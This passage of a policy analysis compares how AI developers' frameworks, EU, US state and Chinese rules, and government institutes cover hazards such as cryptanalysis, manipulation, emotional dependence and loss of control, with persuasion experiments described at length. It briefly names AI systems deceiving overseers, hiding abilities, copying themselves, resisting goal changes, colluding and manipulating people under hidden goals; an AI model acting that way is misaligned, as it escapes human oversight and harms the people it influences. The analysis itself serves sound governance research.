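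Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and that a model which passes may still be dangerous in circumstances nobody tried. Anthropic accepts that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most scientific help from a model. Its testers generally used an earlier version without the usual safeguards, and the company suspects that this version showed some weaknesses more strongly than the final model, which could make the final model look less capable than it is.

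Both companies also take precautions. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 has reached the threshold for known weapons, but protects the model as though it has. It also restricts some advanced biology research on the model, even though it concluded the model was below the threshold for novel weapons. This approach limits the damage from a weak test because the safeguards no longer depend on an exact score.

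Precaution is easiest when the safeguards already exist. Treating a doubtful case as Critical could force OpenAI to halt development, which would hurt the company far more than adding a filter, so it would have a strong incentive to wait for firmer evidence. Precaution also requires a threshold, and OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation or radiological devices.

### Cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and related protections, is a recent example of a dangerous ability that fits poorly into an existing category. OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer to automated attacks and to exploits, which take advantage of flaws in computer systems. Many of these flaws are programming mistakes, but a cryptographic weakness can lie in the mathematics itself and so affect even programs that use the method correctly.

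In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results of this kind from Claude Mythos Preview. The first was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The model worked for about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The second result made the best attacks on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result threatened systems in use, since HAWK was only a candidate and full AES remained unbroken.

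On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, but they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

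Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 lists four cyber tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. None covers cryptanalysis, although in July Anthropic had announced CryptanalysisBench, a set of cryptanalysis tests it worked on with academics. Three weeks after the Mythos card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity. If Anthropic based that judgment on the same kind of tests, it is weak evidence about whether the model could break a cipher.

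OpenAI's High threshold could cover some of these discoveries, because it includes finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The Critical threshold requires working exploits or complete attacks, and a mathematical weakness may need much more work before anyone can use it. The joint statement mentions neither threshold.

Both companies test cryptographic ability before release, so they found this hazard even though no framework specifically required them to look for it. But they had not published what test result would require them to act. They are now strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI already had a separate reason to restrict Astra, which had reached the Critical cyber level. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers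 would initially get Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

Early warning is especially valuable here because cryptography is slow to replace. A company can often fix a software flaw with an update, but a mathematical weakness may require it to replace the method everywhere it is used. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their target for finishing the switch of their own systems to the newer standards, from several years from now to the first half of 2027.

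A threshold for cryptanalysis would be harder to write than one for software exploits, because checking a new attack can take longer than finding it. Claude found the improved attack on AES in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. For subtler results, experts may have to check that even a computer-verified proof proves the right statement. A developer could start by testing for attacks that a computer can run to completion on weakened ciphers. This test would be easy to score but would miss theoretical advances like the one on AES.

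## The risks that laws and government evaluators name

A developer that leaves a risk out of its framework may still be legally required to assess it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules on severe risks from the most capable models, and each set of rules defines which risks it covers. Government institutes also test models, usually by agreement with the companies. Almost all of these lists include biological weapons and cyberattack. They differ on manipulation and loss of control, and most omit slower or less violent harms.

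### The EU's four specified risks

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A risk is systemic if it is specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

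The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company can meet these duties. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, they call the code voluntary. A company that does not sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still comply with the Act but can show this in another way.

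The code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **CBRN weapons and materials:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** a model escapes reliable human control, for example because it deceives people, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
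- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each specified risk, the company must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It cannot use poor tests as a reason to drop a specified risk, which OpenAI's inclusion criteria would allow.

But the code treats all four kinds of CBRN weapon as a single risk and does not expressly require separate tiers for each. This leaves room for documents like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons.

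### The search for other risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on the code's examples, which include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents, near misses, evidence from monitoring released models and information from the EU's AI Office.
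2. It analyses the nature of each risk and where it comes from, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies, the tools it can use or the number of people who use it.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It writes scenarios for each systemic risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour.
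5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk before going ahead with the model.

This procedure can identify hazards that OpenAI's criteria exclude. OpenAI requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, but the code treats speed and irreversibility only as "contributing characteristics", which support a finding of systemic risk but are not required for it. Another contributing characteristic is that a risk grows with the number of users, which matters for harms that are small for each person.

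A hazard is most likely to drop out at the third step. Suppose a company is considering emotional dependence on its chatbot. Public mental health is among the code's examples, and the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. But the risk must be specific to the most advanced abilities, and people also became attached to much weaker chatbots, so the company could in good faith drop the risk before testing. Another company, also in good faith, might decide to test for it because a model with a better memory and a convincing voice creates a different kind of attachment.

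The company must describe its search to the AI Office in a report on each model, so the regulator can at least question a decision to leave something out. If the company identifies a further risk, it must evaluate it, but it can use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable when tiers are unsuitable. This helps with hazards that are hard to measure, but the company may not have decided in advance which test result would require it to act.

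A company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model can predate the code's publication in July 2025 if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk, and must not create a materially different scenario. The company may then skip outside evaluation for that risk. This avoids repeating work after minor updates, but if the older model was causing harm that nobody had noticed, a new model that causes the same harm could still pass the comparison.

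CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough companies adopt it. For hazards outside the four, the code's effect will also depend heavily on how closely the AI Office questions the companies' lists.

### California, New York and Illinois

California took a narrower approach in SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

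The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to either of two outcomes: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

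- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. It also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the class of general-purpose models that includes chatbots. A developer therefore cannot dismiss dangerous advice by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives it. This avoids part of the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

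New York has adopted almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced this with California's thresholds and three pathways. It also specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

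Illinois followed in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the state's law mirrors those of California and New York and covers large-scale harms such as weapons and cyberattacks. The law's main addition is an annual outside audit, which *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes as a check on compliance. The audits, which begin in 2028, may show whether a company follows its framework, but a company could pass without having looked for hazards the law doesn't cover.

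These laws set a much lower severity threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, but the harm must also follow one of the narrow pathways the laws list.

Cyberattack is the clearest example. Read literally, the California and New York definitions cover an attack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal used a model to find software flaws and write the attack code but directed the operation himself, the attack could shut down several hospitals without meeting that condition. Under the EU code, the same attack could count as cyber offence because the model made it easier for a person to carry out.

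There is a similar gap for conventional explosives. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb as deadly as the one in Oklahoma City, the deaths would far exceed the legal minimum. But the bomb is not a CBRN weapon, and the person, not the model, would have committed the murder. Manipulation has no pathway of its own either, although a model that ran a fraud without supervision could fall under theft.

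The state laws also leave the choice of tests to the developer. A company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and whether it uses outside assessors, but neither California nor New York specifies a test or a score. A company could face a fine for breaking its own framework, but a weak framework might still satisfy the law.

### Harm from a single incident

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of the California bill counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By September 2025, when the California State Assembly analysed the final amendments, the casualty threshold had fallen to 50 and the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed. A single disaster could therefore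 qualify with fewer casualties, but it was harder for a series of smaller harms to qualify.

Suppose a model running without supervision tricks 20 million people into paying $100 each over six months, for a total loss of $2 billion. This could have counted as a single scheme under the draft, but a developer could argue that it was 20 million incidents of $100 each under the final law. A prosecutor might reply that the whole campaign was one incident. The law does not define "incident", so a court would have to decide.

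Deaths that occur separately are harder to combine into one incident. In the earlier example of a chatbot that causes 12,000 additional deaths a year, each death involves a different user and a different conversation. The annual toll would be 240 times the legal minimum, but no single incident would come close to that minimum. The case would not meet the pathway test either, since the chatbot did not help with a weapon, escape anyone's control or, on most readings, do something that would be murder or assault.

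Limiting the law to single incidents is reasonable. If a product has a billion users, 50 serious injuries a year is one for every 20 million people. Almost any popular product might cause that many, and a law that classed them all as catastrophic would do little to help regulators decide which ones to worry about. It is also easier to show that a model contributed to one large event than to thousands of scattered ones.

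Legislators could address this by setting a separate, much higher threshold for harm over a year. A threshold of 5,000 deaths, for example, would exclude most ordinary products but include the chatbot. Developers would still have trouble predicting such deaths before release, so the law would probably have to require monitoring afterwards.

The laws do require developers to report some smaller incidents. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must report it within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Officials may therefore learn about a danger before it causes a catastrophe. But an injury that results from a chatbot working more or less as designed is not a loss of control, so these provisions don't require the developer to report it.

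### The British and American institutes

Government institutes choose what to test, so they can evaluate risks outside the legal definitions. But both the British and the American institutes concentrate on security.

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute tests how much models can help with biology, chemistry and hacking, whether they could copy themselves or hide their abilities, and how well their safeguards stand up to attack.

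The institute's researchers have continued to study some social questions since its change of name, including political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. These studies can reveal a hazard that a company missed, but the institute has no legal power to block a release over what it finds.

The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also asked CAISI to look for foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour in models from rival countries.

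The examples did not include loss of control or emotional dependence. CAISI could still test for either, but the word "demonstrable" has some of the same effect as OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, because it gives priority to dangers that people already know how to demonstrate.

CAISI does examine some political content. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured, among other things, how often they repeated misleading narratives from the Chinese government. That measure doesn't show whether a model can change people's minds, which is the ability that matters most for large-scale manipulation.

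### The unpublished White House framework

In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. The order behind it asks companies to let the government preview powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

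The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government responded with 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) found that they disclosed very little, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration also declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

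Officials may have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A detailed test of nuclear knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But neither reason applies to the names of the risk categories. The EU and the American states publish theirs, and a list containing "radiological weapons" or "loss of control" would not help an attacker. Unless officials publish the list, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers any of the risks that other regimes miss.

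### China's broader list

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers a much wider range of risks. They include cyberattacks, loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as well as discrimination, disruption to employment and addiction to humanlike chatbots. But the framework is guidance, and it does not set capability levels at which a developer has to stop work or add particular safeguards.

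China's binding rules for public AI services focus more on content. Providers must test whether their services produce prohibited answers, including politically forbidden material and discrimination. The tests cover discrimination, which American frontier laws do not cover, but they also serve state censorship. They do not show whether a model could help a skilled person build a weapon.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has carried out tests closer to those of Western developers. In July 2025 it published evaluations in seven areas:

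- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- uncontrolled AI research and development;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone in any area, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at influencing people. Treating collusion as a separate area is unusual. The EU code mentions it only as a possible source of risk, and the American laws have no separate category for it. Two systems that each pass a safety test could behave differently when they work together, so testing them separately may not be enough.

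### Hazards and regimes compared

The table combines these lists. "Required" means developers covered by the regime must assess the hazard, and "example" means they must consider it when searching for further risks. "Tested" and "studied" describe an institute's own work. "Named" means an official document lists the hazard without a capability threshold. A dash means the hazard is not in the regime's list or stated remit.

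| Hazard | EU code | California and New York | UK institute | US CAISI, 2025 remit | China's official framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required | Tested | Tested | Named | Tested |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Required | Required | – | – | Nuclear named | – |
| Cyberattack | Required | Required if the model is unsupervised | Tested | Tested | Named | Tested |
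| Loss of control | Required | Required | Tested | – | Named | Tested |
| Manipulation | Required | – | Studied | Foreign influence only | Named | Tested |
| Emotional dependence | Example, under mental health | – | Studied | – | Named | – |
| Discrimination | Example | – | – | – | Named, with separate content tests | – |
| AI-aided seizure of power | Example, under concentration of power | – | – | – | – | – |
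| Collusion between AI systems | Source of risk | – | – | – | – | Tested |

Every row has at least one entry, mainly because of the EU code. Without it, AI-aided seizure of power would have no entry, and no regime in the table would require developers to assess manipulation, emotional dependence or collusion. Even under the code, a company has to test for the last four hazards only if it first decides that they are systemic.

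An entry in the table shows that a company or institute has a reason to look at a hazard, but not how good its test is. Even a "required" entry can therefore give too favourable an impression, as OpenAI's lack of a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons shows.

### Whether other laws fill the gaps

One defence of these short lists is that other laws already cover the remaining hazards. New York's act leaves duties under other laws in place, and according to the EU code, other EU legislation complements its safety chapter. If product liability, data protection and election law work well, adding the harms they cover to a frontier framework might only duplicate those laws.

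Product liability law gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no framework lists. The EU's new directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A company that expects to pay damages may test its chatbot more carefully, even though the directive does not prescribe a test.

But the claimant has to show that the product caused the harm, which is difficult when the same harm often has other causes. Suppose the chatbot's 12,000 additional deaths were all from a cause that already killed 90,000 of its users each year. The chatbot would be responsible for about 12% of the 102,000 deaths. A family that knew only these totals could not show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their relative's death, the usual standard in an American civil case. A record of the conversations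 might provide much stronger evidence, so some families could win while most of the harm went uncompensated.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data before those uses begin. Such an assessment could reveal that a company plans to use people's private conversations to target them with political messages. It would be less useful against a model that persuades people with well-chosen arguments and needs no personal data.

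Election law mostly applies to candidates, parties, advertisers and those who publish their messages. It can require them to disclose who paid for an advertisement, but it does not usually require an AI developer to measure how persuasive its model is. Foreign groups that run networks of fake accounts are also hard to prosecute. Criminal law is even weaker against AI-aided seizures of power. Coups are illegal, but people who carry one out successfully may then control the police and courts.

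The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to filling the gaps. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections and to people's mental well-being. They must also do so before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A social network might therefore detect a manipulation campaign that the model's developer never tested for. But the duty falls on the service where people see the campaign's messages, so the Act does not require a developer whose own products fall outside it to test the model that wrote them.

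## Why persuasion left one list and entered another

OpenAI assessed new models' ability to persuade people before releasing them until April 2025, when it dropped the category. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a capability level for almost the same risk, which the EU's code of practice already required its signatories to assess. The disagreement is more about whether testing before release is a sensible way to deal with the risk than about what models can do.

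### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks in its first Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Strong persuasion, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes a lot of human work. OpenAI's main concern was that a model could produce anything up to its own level of ability at almost no cost. It therefore graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

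| Level | What the model can match | What OpenAI feared | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little | Release allowed |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Cheap help for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns | Release allowed |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | No release |
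| Critical | Nobody: it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of states and theft of secrets | No further development |

The consequences depended on the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative. The High level would have been especially hard to test because its benchmark was a country-wide change agent, whom researchers could not easily recruit. For a comparison with ordinary people, they can pay participants to argue with volunteers and compare the results with a model's.

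The category also included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access.

### The removal and its critics

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a Research Category. The company wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state bills on the same subject. It mentioned its definition of severe harm but did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed.

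OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, would rule out manipulating people's political views. OpenAI would also restrict the use of its products for campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures can catch or discourage bad actors, but none includes a test whose result could delay a release.

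Other categories still cover parts of the old persuasion category. The Research Category on long-range autonomy covers social engineering during an attack, and another covers models that deceive the people overseeing them. The main thing OpenAI stopped tracking was a model's ability to influence the general public.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions from outside the company. Shyam Krishna, a research leader at RAND Europe, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology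 worried that companies might give a risk less priority just as their models approached it.

The only technical reason Zvi Mowshowitz could find for removing persuasion was the criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He argued that persuasion might be irremediable in practice, because people who have been persuaded may see nothing to fix. He accepted that society has to deal with some of the milder effects, but did not accept that it could cope with a model at OpenAI's old Critical level.

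One safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon. Persuasion can also do good. In one set of experiments, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that could not change anyone's mind would be a poor tutor or health adviser, so a developer cannot simply train the ability away.

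### The lists that added manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants. In the current version, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind measures this added harm against a world without generative AI, so the baseline does not rise with each new chatbot.

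If a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind can release it widely only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. The review must include a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. The company has set a lower "tracked" level for CBRN weapons but not for manipulation.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It treats these points as reasons not to require very expensive protection for the model's weights, but it still has a threshold. A company can consider slowness and social defences when deciding how strong its safeguards need to be, without giving up the test.

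Other companies list manipulation in different places. Anthropic leaves it out of its Responsible Scaling Policy but includes it in the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulations.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) names harmful manipulation and warns that a superhuman manipulator could run large disinformation campaigns. The company's only test for it was MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI had developed. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model's persuasive ability did not pose significant risks. But no person took part and nobody's beliefs were at stake, so the score is weak evidence about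 what the model could do to voters or investors.

| Document | Place of persuasion or manipulation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Tracked risk | Four levels, with High blocking release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Removed | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Named risk | None described |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 2026 | Critical level | One exploratory level |
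| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | No category | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, 2025 | Named risk | A tiered system for the risks it covers |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Specified risk | Signatories must set their own tiers |

### What legal pressure produced at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back as one of four named risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document. OpenAI defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. California's law has no separate pathway for manipulation, so the EU code is the more likely reason OpenAI included it.

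The other three risks each have a table with three tiers. In the cyber table, for example, a model moves from the first tier to the second when it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Harmful manipulation has a short paragraph and no table. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the area is new, and says monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluating a model beforehand.

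OpenAI published four levels for persuasion in 2023, so newness is an odd reason for having no tiers. It also wrote down loss-of-control tiers, even though it describes most of them as exploratory. A provisional tier would at least have given outsiders something to criticise and OpenAI's staff something to test against.

The published document only summarizes the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU code, so the full version may include the manipulation tiers the code requires. If it does not, the AI Office has good reason to ask why.

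The gap matters for release decisions. OpenAI says it reviews each category's tiers when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but its published framework has no tiers for manipulation. Because of the law, OpenAI has publicly named the risk and described its approach, but it has not so far published a limit.

### How far a conversation can change someone's mind

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss politics with one of 19 models, and reported the results in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to move them in a chosen direction, then rated the statement again.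 A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The models moved opinion an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group, enough to take someone from mild opposition, at 45, to mild support, at about 54. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their ratings remained, or about four points of a ten-point shift. This is a substantial effect for a few minutes of conversation, but it may not change how people vote, since somebody can become less hostile to a policy and still support the same party.

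Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several possible causes of persuasiveness:

- **Model size:** ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Later training:** two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Personal information:** tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point on average.
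- **Instructions:** telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product rather than the cause of its persuasiveness, since telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

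These results make it harder to decide when to test. A developer that repeated its persuasion tests only after a large increase in computing power could have missed the change in GPT-4o. Google DeepMind partly uses an updated model's size and general benchmark scores to decide whether it needs a full new assessment, but these may not show that the model has become more persuasive. The company may also run lighter versions of its specialised tests, and an update to a chatbot's conversational style would be a good time to run one.

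### From opinions to actions

Google DeepMind researchers studied what people did as well as what they believed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then gave them a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

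The model worked best in finance, where it changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to stake a bonus on their decision. In public policy, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on donations. It was weakest in health, where neither measure of action changed significantly. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from British volunteers may not apply to people elsewhere.

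The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it either to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, or not to deceive people. In the policy conversations, it used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Yet it was about equally successful at changing people's views on policy under both. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

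This complicates any definition that separates manipulation from honest persuasion. Counting manipulative techniques measures how a model behaves but not how much influence it has. Measuring changes in belief captures that influence, but it also counts people who heard a good argument and sensibly changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring both techniques and changes in belief.

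Neither research team tested repeated conversations over months or a model that had become someone's companion. Akbulut and colleagues also did not examine the use of models to write propaganda for other people to spread. They cite other researchers' evidence that models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. Such models would rate at least Medium on OpenAI's 2023 scale.

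### Measuring persuasion before release

Google DeepMind has already used an experiment with human participants to help decide whether to release a model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people, some of whom talked to a model while others read cards. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model but was not clearly more influential. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold, which it did not publish.

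Researchers can therefore measure this ability before release, at least in short text conversations. In one respect it is easier to measure than help with a biological weapon, because they can safely test it directly, by having a model argue about transport policy and seeing whether people change their minds.

A small study can still miss an important increase. Suppose an older model changes the minds of 30% of the people it talks to, and a developer tests the old and new models on 200 people each. The developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level only if the new model persuaded about 43%. With 2,000 people per model, 34% would be enough. If each participant cost £5, the larger study would cost £20,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

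The harm that would follow is much harder to estimate. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of a country's 30 million voters to talk to its chatbot, and one in 25 of those people changes their vote. That would change 24,000 votes, enough to decide a very close election but not most elections. An experiment can help estimate the one in 25, but not whether 2% of voters would ever talk to the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a machine.

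OpenAI's "measurable" criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, so the company could accept all of these results and still say that persuasion doesn't meet it. But its biological tests also measure an ability several steps away from the harm. If such indirect tests are good enough for biology, difficulty of measurement alone is a weak reason to leave persuasion off the list.

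### Watching for misuse or setting a limit

The best argument for monitoring is that the harm from persuasion depends on who is using the model, how many people they reach and whether they are hiding their identity, which a developer can see only after release. The same conversation might be part of a legitimate campaign or a foreign influence operation. Monitoring can also uncover tactics nobody thought to test, and a company can close an account without taking a useful model away from everyone else.

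A company can monitor only what passes through its own systems. It may see a user generate 1,000 messages without knowing where they appear or whether anyone believes them. It also cannot monitor a stolen or openly released model. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model with innocent-looking instructions was often as influential as one told to manipulate, which suggests that a monitor searching for threats, guilt and false urgency could miss an effective campaign built on selected facts.

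The value of monitoring also depends on timing. If investigators discover an operation a week after an election, they can close the accounts, but officials cannot easily rerun the vote. Monitoring works better against a scam that continues for months, since closing each account prevents further losses.

A threshold has its own weaknesses. Nobody knows how many points of opinion change would amount to a severe risk, and a limit that is too low would restrict models for explaining things well. A limit on frontier models would also do little about weaker models that other people adapt. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of several replies. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about six points to nine, the same as a version of GPT-4o.

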